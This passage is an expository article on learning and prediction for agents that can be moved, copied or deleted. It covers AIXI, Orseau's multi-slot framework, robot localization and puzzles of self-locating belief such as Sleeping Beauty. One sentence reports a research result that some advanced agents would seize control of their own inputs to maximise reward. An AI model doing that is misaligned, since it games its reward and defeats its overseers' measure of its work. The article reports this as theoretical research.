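# Learning and prediction for agents that can be moved or copied within their environment

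## What reinforcement learning assumes about where an agent is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn from reward. The agent acts, its environment responds with something the agent can observe, and over many rounds the agent learns which actions lead to rewarding observations. Nearly all of the theory assumes that the agent is one thing with one stream of experience. But a computer program's owner can stop it on one machine and resume it on another, run two copies of it side by side, or erase it. A program that can be treated this way still has to predict what it will observe and decide what to do, but the textbook definitions of prediction and value do not always specify what those terms mean for it.

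There is little research on this question, and almost all of it is theoretical. Its core is two papers that Laurent Orseau published in 2014, and the notation below comes from the first, *The Multi-slot Framework*.

### One agent, one stream of observations

At each time step $t$, the agent outputs an action $a_t$, the environment returns an observation $o_t$, and a function $r$ gives the reward $r(o_t)$ for that observation. The agent remembers its interaction history $h_{\prec t}$, which is the sequence of all its actions and observations before step $t$, and nothing else. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that maps any history to an action, so $a_t = \pi(h_{\prec t})$. From the agent's side, an environment $\mu$ is a table of probabilities, where $\mu(o \mid h_{\prec t}a)$ is the probability that the next observation is $o$ if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h_{\prec t}$.

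The value of taking action $a$ and following $\pi$ from then on is

$$V^\pi_\mu(h_{\prec t}, a) := \sum_o \mu(o \mid h_{\prec t}a)\,\bigl[\,r(o) + \gamma\, V^\pi_\mu(h_{\prec t}ao)\,\bigr]$$

and $V^\pi_\mu(h_{\prec t})$ is the same thing with $a$ set to whatever $\pi$ recommends. In words: go through every observation that might come next, add its reward to the value of the situation it would leave the agent in, and average the results by probability. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, shrinks rewards that are further off and so keeps the total finite. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth 10, and a single reward of 1 that arrives after a delay of ten steps is worth about 0.35. The definition is recursive, since the value on the left appears again inside the bracket with a history one step longer.

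### AIMU and AIXI

An agent that knows its environment and has unlimited computing power can simply pick the best policy. This agent is AIMU:

$$\pi_\mu(h_{\prec t}) := \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} V^\pi_\mu(h_{\prec t})$$

AIMU follows the policy in the set $\Pi$ of all policies that has the highest expected discounted reward in $\mu$. It already knows how $\mu$ works, although $\mu$ may contain chance events that it cannot predict.

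AIXI, an invention of the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, does the same without knowing the environment. It needs a prior, meaning a weight for each environment before any evidence comes in, and it takes the Solomonoff prior:

$$w_\nu := 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces environment $\nu$ on some fixed universal computer. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program starts out 1,024 times as heavy as one that needs 20 bits. The value of a policy over a whole set $\mathcal{M}$ of environments is then the weighted sum of its values in each, and AIXI maximises that sum over the set $\mathcal{M}_U$ of all computable environments:

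$$V^\pi_{\mathcal{M}}(h_{\prec t}) := \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu V^\pi_\nu(h_{\prec t}), \qquad \pi_\xi(h_{\prec t}) := \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} V^\pi_{\mathcal{M}_U}(h_{\prec t})$$

AIXI chooses the actions that work best on average across every world a program could generate, giving simpler worlds more weight. The formula contains the initial weights. AIXI learns by using Bayes' rule to multiply the weight of each environment $\nu$ by the probability of the observations so far under $\nu$. This eliminates deterministic environments that would have produced a different history and leaves the relative weights of the other deterministic ones unchanged.

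Hutter's overview, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), presents AIXI as seemingly the first complete theory of an optimal agent in an unknown computable environment. The claim of optimality needs qualifying, because program length depends on the choice of universal computer, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives two choices of universal prior that make AIXI misbehave drastically. AIXI also explores too little to correct a bad prior, so the bias is permanent. Nor could anyone build AIXI. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) lists perfect memory, enormous computing resources and an inability to modify itself among its unrealistic assumptions. The idealisation is still useful here, because if an agent with unlimited computing power and a complete description of its world has no defined answer to "what will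 I observe next?", more computing power would not provide one.

### What the value function takes for granted

The sum over $o$ in the value function assumes that exactly one of the possible observations will occur, so their probabilities add up to one. The bracketed term then continues from the longer history $h_{\prec t}ao$ as if only the agent that chose $a$ now holds that memory. Each history therefore has one continuation, which belongs to the same agent. As Orseau remarks, the traditional framework leaves no ambiguity about what an agent's future observations are.

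Relocation, meaning any change in where an agent runs or acts, breaks this assumption in some cases but not others. In an ordinary move, the agent changes location as a foreseeable result of its own action, as when a robot drives through a door. In an unannounced move, something moves the agent without notifying it. In a copy, the agent's program and memory end up running in several places at once, and in a deletion, they stop running where they were.

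Reinforcement learning can handle both kinds of move by treating location as part of the environment's hidden state. Let $x$ be the agent's location. If the modeller knows how actions change $x$ and how $x$ affects what the agent sees, summing over the possible values of $x$ gives a single probability $\mu(o \mid h_{\prec t}a)$ for each next observation, which is all the value function requires.

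The companion paper, Orseau's *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (2014), gives the example of a world of numbered places in which action 1 moves the agent to the next place and gives a reward of $R$, while action 0 leaves it where it is and gives $R'$. One of the proofs uses an ordinary environment with only one place, which also gives a reward of $R$ for action 1 and $R'$ for action 0. No sequence of actions can distinguish the two worlds, because moving between places doesn't change any observation or reward the agent could receive.

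### The kidnapped robot

Engineers have dealt with unannounced moves for decades. In *Robust Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots*, Thrun, Fox and colleagues (2000) describe the "kidnapped robot problem", in which a robot that knows its position well is teleported elsewhere without being told. They consider this harder than starting with no idea of its position, because a kidnapped robot may firmly believe it is somewhere it is not. Researchers mainly use the problem to test whether a robot can recover from a catastrophic error about its position.

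The robotics literature credits the problem to *Error Correction in Mobile Robot Map Learning* (Engelson and McDermott, 1992). That paper focuses on maps, and argues that efforts to keep errors out of a robot's map must reach diminishing returns and that a robot should detect and correct the errors it has. The name has since changed a little. *Monte Carlo Localization* (Fox, Burgard and colleagues, 1999) uses the term "hijacked robot problem", which it traces to a 1994 work by Engelson, for a robot that merely doesn't know where it started.

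The standard treatment is a Bayes filter, which keeps a probability $Bel(x)$ for every possible position and updates it at each step:

$$Bel(x_t) = \eta\; p(o_t \mid x_t) \int p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\, Bel(x_{t-1})\, dx_{t-1}$$

The integral updates the old belief for the agent's movement, using a motion model that gives the probability of reaching $x_t$ from $x_{t-1}$. The sensor model $p(o_t \mid x_t)$ then gives more weight to positions that fit the latest reading, and $\eta$ rescales the result so the probabilities add up to one.

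The motion model has to give kidnapping some probability, as a small example shows. A robot stands still in room A of a four-room building, certain of where it is. Only room B has a window. The robot's camera reports a window with probability 0.9 in room B and, by mistake, with probability 0.05 in each of the other rooms. If the motion model gives kidnapping zero probability, the robot's belief that it is in room B is zero, and it stays zero even after a thousand window reports, because each report only multiplies it by another number.

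Now suppose the motion model includes a 4% chance at each step that someone picks the robot up and puts it down in a room chosen at random (possibly the same one). Before the first report the belief in A is 0.97 and in each other room 0.01. A window report multiplies the figure for A by 0.05, which gives 0.0485, and the figure for B by 0.9, which gives 0.009. Rooms C and D get 0.0005 each. The four numbers add up to 0.0585, and dividing by that total gives the new belief. Repeating the whole cycle for further window reports gives:

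| Room | Before any report | After one window report | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.970 | 0.829 | 0.219 | 0.016 |
| B | 0.010 | 0.154 | 0.771 | 0.982 |
| C and D together | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

A single odd report is probably a camera error, but two suggest that the robot has been kidnapped. The total of 0.0585 is also the probability that the robot should have given to a window report before it came. After three window reports, it should give another one a probability of about 0.86. The robot's beliefs about its location have changed almost completely, but it has had one well-defined prediction at every step.

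Real buildings have too many positions to list in a table. Monte Carlo localization, an application of the particle filter, instead represents the belief as a set of guessed positions. It moves each guess according to the motion model and reweights it using the latest sensor reading. The zero problem returns in another form. Once the belief is confident, all the guesses are in room A. If someone then carries the robot to room B, there may be no guess there whose weight the sensor readings can raise. Fox and colleagues therefore add a few guesses at uniformly random positions after each step.

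Thrun and colleagues, a team with the same four members, later called such fixes mathematically questionable because the resulting cloud no longer approximates the correct distribution. This objection holds if the motion model rules out kidnapping, since the stray guesses then distort the belief. But if the model includes a small chance of a jump to anywhere, as in the four rooms, drawing guesses from it produces strays in the right proportion. Their remedy, Mixture-MCL, generates some guesses backwards, by picking positions that would explain the latest reading and then weighting them by how well they agree with the earlier belief. They report faster recovery from kidnapping than with any earlier variant, and good results with as few as 50 guesses. The method needs a sensor model that can quickly propose positions for a given reading, which they had to learn from data beforehand.

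All of this is ordinary probability plus engineering. AIXI wouldn't need the engineering, because the computable environments it considers already include worlds where something occasionally teleports the agent.

### Deletion and copying

When an agent is deleted, its history has no continuation. The standard formulas don't allow for this, because they require the probabilities of the next observation to add up to one, so some observation always follows. One fix is to let the probabilities add up to less than one and treat the remainder as the chance that nothing follows, with a value of zero. This makes the value function work again, but the choice of zero matters, because an agent whose rewards were all negative would prefer deletion.

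Copying an agent challenges this assumption more than moving it does. In Orseau's terms, a slot is a place, such as a computer or a robot body, that can hold and run one agent. Suppose the agent in slot 1 takes an action, and the environment copies it into slot 2, so that it runs in both. The agent in slot 1 then sees a red screen and receives a reward of 1, while the agent in slot 2 sees a blue screen and receives no reward. None of this is random, and AIMU, which knows its environment, can predict all of it.

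When a coin toss decides between red and blue for a single agent, each colour has probability one half, exactly one of them occurs, and the expected reward for the step is 0.5. When the agent is copied, red and blue both occur for certain, each for an agent that remembers having taken the action. If both colours get probability 1, the probabilities add up to 2 and the value function no longer computes an average. If the agent counts only what happens in slot 1, the step is worth 1; if it counts only slot 2, the step is worth 0; if it averages over the copies, the step is worth 0.5. Even the complete description of the environment gives no reason to choose one of these calculations over the others.

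Treating the location as a hidden part of the environment's state worked for the robot, but it does not help when the agent is copied. In the Bayes filter, $x$ has one true value, and the belief represents uncertainty about that value. After the copy, the true state is "one agent in slot 1 and one in slot 2", which was already known before the copy. The environment's probabilities therefore don't cover any remaining question about which colour comes "next".

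One can still treat a copy as a coin toss and give each continuation probability one half. Orseau constructs an environment that allows an exact comparison between copying and coin tosses. It copies every agent at every step and sends the observation 0 to one copy and 1 to the other, so after $t$ steps there are $2^t$ agents and every string of $t$ digits is the memory of one of them. A run of $t$ zeros would have probability $2^{-t}$ if the digits came from fair coin tosses, but in this environment some agent is certain to have seen it.

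The two worlds can look much the same to the agents in them. After ten steps, 672 of the 1,024 agents remember between four and six ones, as a fair coin would typically produce, and most of the copies would have found one half a serviceable prediction. That is a decent argument for the coin-toss reply, but it relies on counting every copy equally, which was the point in dispute. One half may well be the right number, but deriving it requires adding an assumption about copies to $\mu$.

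Moving an agent is also similar to copying it, because software is usually moved by copying it to the destination and erasing the original. If both happen within one time step (cut-and-paste), only one agent exists at any time and the standard theory applies. If the erasure happens a step late, two agents exist briefly and the standard theory does not apply.

### Parfit's teletransporter and the road from AIXI

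Orseau takes this puzzle from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A device scans and disassembles a person's body, sends the information at the speed of light to a distant place, and reassembles the same body there. Is it the same person? Would someone who knew the procedure agree to it for a large enough reward, and would the answer change if the device built the new body before taking the old one apart?

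Orseau points out that the technology to teleport artificial agents already exists, even if agents of the kind he had in mind did not. He also asks which future agents an agent should plan its actions to benefit, rather than what the agent is. On his account, an agent's identity consists in how it plans its future, and a value function specifies that plan. This gives a program something it can calculate, but leaves open whether the person who steps out of Parfit's device is the one who stepped in.

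The question also continued a line of work in which Orseau and Mark Ring had been removing AIXI's assumptions. AIXI stands outside its world and exchanges only actions and observations with it. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) lets the agent alter its own inputs and lets the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. The interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013) summarises one result, that some advanced agents would take direct control of their inputs to maximise their reward. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes furthest, with an agent that the environment itself computes. The 2014 papers are deliberately less general. In them the environment can copy an agent from slot to slot or delete it, but cannot read what a slot contains. This limit, and a further restriction that keeps the copies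 from interacting, allowed Orseau to prove theorems about what such agents would choose.

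## A formal model of agents that are moved, copied and deleted

Orseau's multi-slot framework keeps the actions, observations and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning but replaces the single agent with a population that can grow and shrink. At any moment the world contains a finite number of agents, each in a numbered slot. The basic definitions provide an exact record of which slot each agent occupied and which agent it came from, but they don't specify what an agent should expect or want.

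### Slots and copy sets

Slots are memory spaces numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. The memory of slot $i$ at time $t$ is a string of bits, $m^i_t$. This string is either empty or an agent, which is a program that takes an observation and returns an action and a new memory that replaces the old one. The agent set $S_t$ is the set of non-empty slots at time $t$. In Orseau's slides for *The Multi-Slot Framework* (2014), an empty slot is a robot on stand-by with nothing in its memory.

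Because an agent returns a new memory as well as an action, the definition covers programs that rewrite themselves. In the earlier framework of Orseau and Ring, an agent can only propose its next program, and the environment determines which program it gets. The multi-slot framework restricts the environment to copying a slot's contents whole or erasing them. The environment must be computable, but the agents need not be. They run on an oracle, a hypothetical machine that can run even uncomputable programs, so AIXI can occupy a slot.

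Orseau describes copying with a set of yes-or-no values. The copy instance $\dot c^{\,ij}_t$ is 1 if the environment copies the contents of slot $i$ into slot $j$ at step $t$, and 0 if it does not. The copy set of slot $i$ is the set of slots that receive its agent:

$$\dot c^{\,i}_t := \{\, j : \dot c^{\,ij}_t = 1 \,\}$$

This one definition covers every kind of relocation:

| Copy set of slot 1 | What happens to the agent in slot 1 |
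|---|---|
| {1} | It stays where it is |
| {2} | It moves to slot 2 (cut-and-paste) |
| {1, 2} | It stays, and a copy appears in slot 2 |
| {2, 3} | Copies appear in slots 2 and 3, and none remains in slot 1 |
| ∅ | The environment deletes it |

An agent stays in its slot only if the environment copies the slot to itself. Any slot that is in no copy set at a step is empty afterwards, so the environment deletes an agent by not copying it anywhere. In a copy with delayed deletion, the copy set of slot 1 is {1, 2} at one step and ∅ at the next.

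The environment makes all the copies in a step at once, so the agents in slots 1 and 2 can swap places without a spare slot if slot 1 has the copy set {2} and slot 2 has the copy set {1}. An agent can be copied to several slots, but no slot can receive copies from two different slots in the same step, so agents cannot merge.

### The order of events in one step

At time 0 the number of agents must be finite. Orseau's definitions of value assume a single agent, in slot 1. Every time step then has the same three stages:

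1. Each agent takes in its latest observation, outputs an action and updates its memory. The environment receives all the actions, each labelled with its slot number.
2. The environment determines the copy sets and makes the copies.
3. The environment sends an observation to every slot that now contains an agent.

The environment's record of the step consists of the actions, the copy sets and the observations, all with their slot numbers: $\dot h_t = \dot a_t \dot c_t \dot o_t$. The dots distinguish this full record from the history $h_t = a_t o_t$ that an agent keeps. A multi-slot environment is a probability distribution over copy sets and observations, given everyone's actions:

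$$\dot\nu(\dot c_{1:t}\,\dot o_{1:t} \mid \dot a_{1:t})$$

These probabilities obey the usual rules even when agents split. In the earlier example of the red and blue screens, "copy set {1, 2}, red in slot 1, blue in slot 2" is a single outcome with probability 1. If a coin toss instead determines whether the environment makes the extra copy, there are two outcomes with probability 0.5 each, one with two agents and one with a single agent. Slot 1 then contains an agent with probability 1 and slot 2 with probability 0.5. These sum to 1.5, the expected number of agents, which can be larger than 1.

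An agent still has difficulty getting from this distribution to a prediction of its own next observation, because it lacks direct access to much of the environment's record, including its slot number, the copy sets and the other agents' actions. An environment can reveal some of this, for instance by showing the slot number as part of the observation. Otherwise the agent has to infer where it might be from its own history and whatever it knows about the environment.

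### One past and several possible futures

A slot history is the sequence of slots an agent has occupied. Orseau gives the example $s_{9:13} = (8, 2, 3, 3, 7)$. The agent is in slot 8 at time 9. The environment moves or copies it to slot 2 at step 10 and to slot 3 at step 11, leaves it in slot 3 at step 12, and moves or copies it to slot 7 at step 13.

Every agent has exactly one slot history from time 0 to the present. A slot can't receive copies from two places, so the contents of the agent's current slot came from exactly one slot at the previous step. The same is true of that earlier slot, and so on back to time 0. In the forward direction, a slot's contents may be copied to no slots or to several, because a copy set can be empty or contain many slots.

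An agent's own history follows this path. At step $k$ it acts in the slot it occupied at the end of the previous step, $s_{k-1}$, and receives its observation in the slot it occupies after the copy, $s_k$:

$$h_k = a_k^{\,s_{k-1}}\, o_k^{\,s_k}$$

When an agent moves, it acts in one slot and gets the response in another, but its memory contains only the action and the response.

Orseau then narrows the general definition of an agent to history-based agents, whose memory contains a fixed policy and an interaction history. At each step, the agent only adds its new action and observation to the history. Two agents with the same policy and history therefore always choose the same action, whatever slots they are in.

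If the population starts with one such agent with an empty memory, then at time $t$ every agent remembers exactly $t$ steps. It therefore always knows how much time has passed, even if it doesn't know where it is. The model also doesn't allow backups. Every agent acts at every step, and the environment can only copy what a slot contains now, so it cannot store an agent today and restart it next week with today's memory. This is a real limit, because people often restore old versions of software.

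The agent's memories are also always true. This may not hold if the environment can rewrite the agent's memory, as in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012). There, an agent can prove that its memory was altered if it contains an action that its own policy would not have chosen. But the environment can avoid this by letting the memory grow for a while, erasing the second half of the new part, changing the last remaining observation, and repeating. The memory still grows overall, and every action in it is one that the agent would have taken. A multi-slot environment can't rewrite memories, so an agent in a slot may be wrong about where it is, but not about what it did or saw.

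### A worked example with two slots

In this example, an environment with two slots follows a fixed schedule. It copies the agent from slot 1 into both slots at step 1, deletes the agent in slot 1 at step 2, moves the remaining agent from slot 2 to slot 1 at step 3, and copies it into both slots again at step 4. The actions are 0 and 1, and the observations are colours. The three middle columns below are the environment's record, and the last two are the agents' own histories at the end of each step.

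| Step | Actions | Copy sets | Observations | History in slot 1 | History in slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | slot 1: 1 | slot 1: {1, 2} | slot 1: red; slot 2: blue | 1 red | 1 blue |
| 2 | slot 1: 0; slot 2: 1 | slot 1: ∅; slot 2: {2} | slot 2: green | (empty) | 1 blue, 1 green |
| 3 | slot 2: 0 | slot 2: {1} | slot 1: red | 1 blue, 1 green, 0 red | (empty) |
| 4 | slot 1: 1 | slot 1: {1, 2} | slot 1: blue; slot 2: blue | 1 blue, 1 green, 0 red, 1 blue | 1 blue, 1 green, 0 red, 1 blue |

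At step 2 the two agents have the same policy but choose different actions, because one remembers red and the other remembers blue. The agent in slot 1 outputs 0, and the environment deletes it before sending any response. Its last complete memory is "1 red", and no agent has that memory afterwards.

The final agent in slot 1 has the slot history (1, 2, 2, 1, 1), and the one in slot 2 has (1, 2, 2, 1, 2). Each has one past, and the two pasts are identical until the last step. The agent at time 0 had three futures: a branch that ended at step 2 and two that are still running at step 4.

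A camera pointing at slot 1 would have recorded red, nothing, red, blue. The agent in slot 1 at the end remembers blue, green, red, blue. Both records are accurate, but they differ because the agent's memories come from a chain of copies that was not always in slot 1. An agent that wants to maximise "future rewards in slot 1" therefore has a different goal from one that wants to maximise the rewards its successors will remember.

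The agents cannot tell from their final memories that a copy, a move or a deletion took place, because an ordinary environment with one agent and no slots could have produced the same four colours in response to the same four actions. Since the two final memories are identical, neither agent can tell which slot it is in, even if it knows the whole schedule. It can only assign a probability to each slot, which Orseau defines by comparing how likely the agent's history is in each. The two agents will also keep choosing the same actions until they receive different observations.

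### Why the observations come after the copy

The order of the last two stages determines when copies become different agents. Copies have identical memories when they are made, including the action just taken. Each copy then receives its own observation, so their memories can differ by the end of the same step. In the example, this is why one agent remembers red and the other blue after step 1.

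If the environment instead sent the observation before making the copies, both copies would inherit the same colour and the same reward. With the same policy, they would also choose the same next action, so they could begin to differ only at the following step. An agent deciding whether to accept copying would face a single reward for that step, but the question of which copy's rewards count would still arise one step later.

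The order also affects what a deleted agent receives. In Orseau's order, the environment deletes an agent before it can receive a response to its last action, so it gets no reward for that action. If the observation came first, the agent would get one more reward, and the environment would then erase the agent's memory of that reward.

In Orseau's environment that doubles the number of agents at every step, for example, there are eight agents with eight different memories after three steps. If observations came before copying, there would still be eight agents but at most four different memories, because the first observation would go to a single agent before any copies existed. Orseau has a theorem that this environment contains, in parallel, every deterministic environment with one agent and two possible observations. The theorem requires every string of digits to occur, and he notes that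 it fails if the observations come first.

### Copies that cannot affect one another

In the general definition, what happens to one agent may depend on what all the others do, since the distribution $\dot\nu$ takes everyone's actions into account. Orseau's value functions and theorems use a narrower class, the history-based environments, which satisfy the following condition for every slot $j$:

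$$\dot\nu(\dot c^{\,ij}_t\,\dot o^{\,j}_t \mid \dot h_{\prec t}\,\dot a_t) = \dot\nu(\dot c^{\,ij}_t\,\dot o^{\,j}_t \mid h^i_{\prec t}\,a^i_t,\, i,\, j)$$

The left side is the probability that the environment copies the agent from slot $i$ to slot $j$ and shows it a particular observation there, given the full record of every slot. The right side conditions only on the agent's own history and action and the two slot numbers. If the two sides are always equal, what the other agents do and what happens to them has no effect on this one.

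The example in the table meets this condition. The environment deletes the agent in slot 1 at step 2 because of its slot and the length of its history, whatever its copy does. A rule that deleted it only if the agent in slot 2 output 1 would break the condition. So would a rule that moved an agent into slot 1 whenever that slot was free, because the move would depend on what happened to another agent. A history-based environment must assign slots so that two agents can never arrive at the same one, whatever they do.

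Slot numbers remain in the formula, so the environment may still treat two agents with identical histories differently. Orseau compares copies under this restriction to agents in parallel universes. However, these universes share an origin, and a single program generates them all. The more the universes differ, the more complex that program must be, and so the less weight it gets under the Solomonoff prior.

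The restriction excludes a good deal:

- **Messages.** If one copy could write to another, the second copy's observation would depend on the first copy's action.
- **Competition.** Two copies cannot bid for the same prize, because what each receives would depend on the other's bid.
- **Shared tasks.** Two robots with the same program cannot carry a table together and get a reward only if both lift.
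- **Scarce resources.** Two copies cannot draw on one battery or one bank account if the use that one makes of it changes what the other observes.

Copies would often be most useful in these situations. Ordinary multi-agent theory covers them, but usually with a fixed number of agents. The games in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) have $n$ players throughout, and each player's observations can depend on the actions of all $n$. Orseau's general definition allows both interaction and a changing number of agents, but his results do not cover that combination. In his slides, he calls the framework "almost multi-agent AIXI".

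Orseau left out interaction between copies to avoid a problem that arises when AIXI treats a copy of itself as part of its environment. Treating other agents this way is common, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) formalizes it by fixing the policies of some agents in an environment for $k$ agents, which produces an environment for the remaining agents. This works for AIXI if the other agents are computable. But a copy of AIXI is not computable, because AIXI itself is not, and AIXI gives weight only to computable environments. It therefore gives no weight to an environment that contains the copy. This is a case of what Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls the grain-of-truth problem, which was still open when Orseau wrote.

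Biologists and computer scientists use a similar assumption for other populations that split and die out. In *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Branching Markov Decision Processes*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021) study entities that each turn into any number of new entities at each step, possibly none. As in the multi-slot framework, an entity continues to exist by producing a copy of itself. Hahn and colleagues assume that the entities don't interact, which they consider appropriate where resources are practically unlimited, as in the early stage of an epidemic or for jobs in cloud computing.

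One of their examples shows how much the assumption simplifies the calculation. A computing task takes 8 hours on the main server. A controller can instead split it into three smaller tasks of 1.6 hours each, with 1 hour of extra work to split the task and merge the results. The total is $1 + 3 \times 1.6 = 5.8$ hours of computing, so splitting is better. The calculation can treat each small task separately and add up the hours because none of them slows down the others.

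The controller in this example is outside the population, so it can count every task and minimise the sum without having to determine which of the three small tasks continues the original one. In the multi-slot framework, each agent chooses its actions from inside a slot, using only its own history. Even if copies don't interact, the agent needs a rule for which of their observations to count as its own future.

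## What an agent should believe before and after it is copied

An agent that knows exactly how its environment copies agents may still not know, after being copied, which copy it is. This looks like ordinary uncertainty about location, and Orseau has a formula for it. The agent's uncertainty before being copied is stranger, because it isn't clear that there is any fact for it to be uncertain about.

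### The probability of being in a slot

Let $\dot\nu^i(h_{\prec t})$ be the probability that slot $i$ contains an agent with history $h_{\prec t}$ at time $t$. In slightly simplified notation, Orseau's probability that an agent with this history is in slot $i$ is

$$P^i_{\dot\nu}(h_{\prec t}) := \frac{\dot\nu^i(h_{\prec t})}{\sum_j \dot\nu^j(h_{\prec t})}$$

The formula takes how likely the history is in each slot and rescales these values to add up to one. Rescaling is necessary because several slots can hold the same history at once. At the end of the earlier two-slot example, the numerator is 1 for each slot and the denominator is 2, so each slot gets one half.

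Copying can also depend on chance. Suppose a single agent is in slot 1 and the environment tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent stays where it is, and if it lands tails, the environment copies the agent into slots 1 and 2. Every agent then sees the same grey screen, so no agent's history reveals the result. Slot 1 is certain to contain an agent with this history, and slot 2 contains one with probability 0.5. These probabilities sum to 1.5, so the formula gives slot 1 a probability of two thirds and slot 2 one third.

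The same rescaling produces a probability for the coin, although Orseau's formula covers only slots and this extension is not his:

| Coin | Slot | Probability that an agent is there | After dividing by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Tails | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Tails | 2 | 0.5 | 1/3 |

Heads now has a probability of one third. This is odd, because the agent knew that the coin was fair and has since seen only a grey screen that it was certain to see.

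In 1,000 separate runs of the experiment, the coin would land heads about 500 times, leaving 500 agents, and tails about 500 times, leaving 1,000 agents. About a third of the 1,500 agents are therefore in runs that landed heads. The formula gives one third because it counts agents, whereas counting runs would give one half.

Once the agent has probabilities for the slots, it can predict its next observation. If the environment is about to show red in slot 1 and blue in slot 2, the agent should expect blue with probability one third. Seeing blue would prove that the coin landed tails, and seeing red would raise the probability of heads back to one half. The robot in the four-room building did the same kind of calculation.

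However, nothing in the environment's description requires an agent to count every slot equally. An agent could give slot 1 double weight because the original was there, and its probabilities would still add up to one. The best-known defence of equal weights comes from philosophy.

### Dr Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga imagines that Dr Evil is sitting in a battlestation on the Moon, threatening to destroy the Earth. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a laboratory on Earth. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the same message. If Dup goes through the motions of deactivating the battlestation and surrendering, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Elga concludes that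 Dr Evil should surrender. His argument has five steps:

1. The message is credible, because the Force is known to be able to make duplicates.
2. Nothing in the reader's experience tells him whether he is Dr Evil or Dup.
3. The two possibilities do not differ about what the world is like. Both men exist, and the reader may know everything about each of them. What he doesn't know is which one he is. Philosophers describe this with *centred worlds*, where a centred world is a possible world plus a marked individual and time within it.
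4. Centred worlds deserve equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals cannot tell their situations apart. This is Elga's principle of indifference. It gives the reader a 50% probability of being Dup.
5. Destroying the Earth is not worth a 50% risk of torture.

The philosophical argument is about the principle of indifference rather than the decision to surrender, because a villain who didn't mind torture could agree on every probability and still refuse. Two of Orseau's history-based agents cannot tell their situations apart if and only if they have the same history. In a deterministic environment, his formula gives every slot with that history the same probability, as Elga's principle would.

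Elga doesn't simply assert the principle. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, goes through his argument for it, which compares two cases. In one, experimenters put a man called Al and his duplicate to sleep, toss a coin that has a 10% chance of heads, and wake them both. Let $a$ be the probability that someone who wakes should give to being Al. In the other case, the experimenters wake only one of them and tell him that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is Dup. Elga thinks that this person should still give heads a probability of 10%. He then carries this number over to the case in which both wake. If either of them supposes "heads and I am Al, or tails and I am Dup", heads should again have a probability of 10%. If the coin has no bearing on which of the two he is, this requires

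$$\frac{0.1a}{0.1a + 0.9(1-a)} = 0.1$$

and the only solution is $a = 1/2$. If $a$ were 0.9, the left side would be 0.5, and a piece of news that seems to have nothing to do with the coin would raise the probability of heads from 10% to 50%.

Jones and Müller (2024), in *Thinking twice inside the box*, are not sure that Elga's argument works. News that links two unrelated matters can be informative about both. Suppose we replace "I am Al" with "I won the lottery" and "I am Dup" with "I lost". Someone who learns that either the coin landed heads and he won, or it landed tails and he lost, should be nearly certain of tails, even though the lottery has nothing to do with the coin. The news would be uninformative about the coin only if winning and losing had been equally likely to begin with. Jones and Müller therefore think that Elga's argument relies on a further intuition that the two copies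 are on an equal footing. That intuition is hard to resist, but it is very close to the argument's conclusion.

### One half or one third

Elga's principle applies only to agents within the same possible world. In the coin example, heads and tails are different worlds, so the principle makes the two tails slots equally probable but does not determine the probability of heads. The example is a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, one of several puzzles, including the absent-minded driver, about agents who can't tell apart the points at which they act.

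Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She cannot tell the wakings apart. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? This story can't take place in the multi-slot framework, because the environment cannot erase memories and agents always know how many steps have passed. The coin example uses slots 1 and 2 in place of Monday and Tuesday.

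"Thirders" say that Beauty should give heads a probability of one third when she wakes. Elga argued for this in an earlier paper, *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). He reasoned that if the experimenters told Beauty it was Monday, she should give heads one half, because they could just as well toss the fair coin after she wakes on Monday. So "heads and Monday" must be as probable as "tails and Monday". If they told her that the coin had landed tails, she should consider Monday and Tuesday equally probable, so "tails and Monday" must be as probable as "tails and Tuesday". All three possibilities are therefore equally probable, at one third each.

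"Halfers" reply that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so waking gives her no new information about the coin and should not change her belief. They disagree with each other about what happens next. The philosopher David Lewis applied ordinary conditioning, so that on learning it is Monday, Beauty should raise heads to two thirds, even if the experimenters have not yet tossed the coin. "Double halfers" avoid this strange result by keeping heads at one half. They first assign probabilities to whole worlds, changing them only if the evidence rules a world out, and then divide each world's probability among the agents in it who have the same evidence. The price is that they give up the usual conditioning formula. The three positions on the coin example are:

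| | Heads, slot 1 | Tails, slot 1 | Tails, slot 2 | Heads, after learning "slot 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Halfer (Lewis) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

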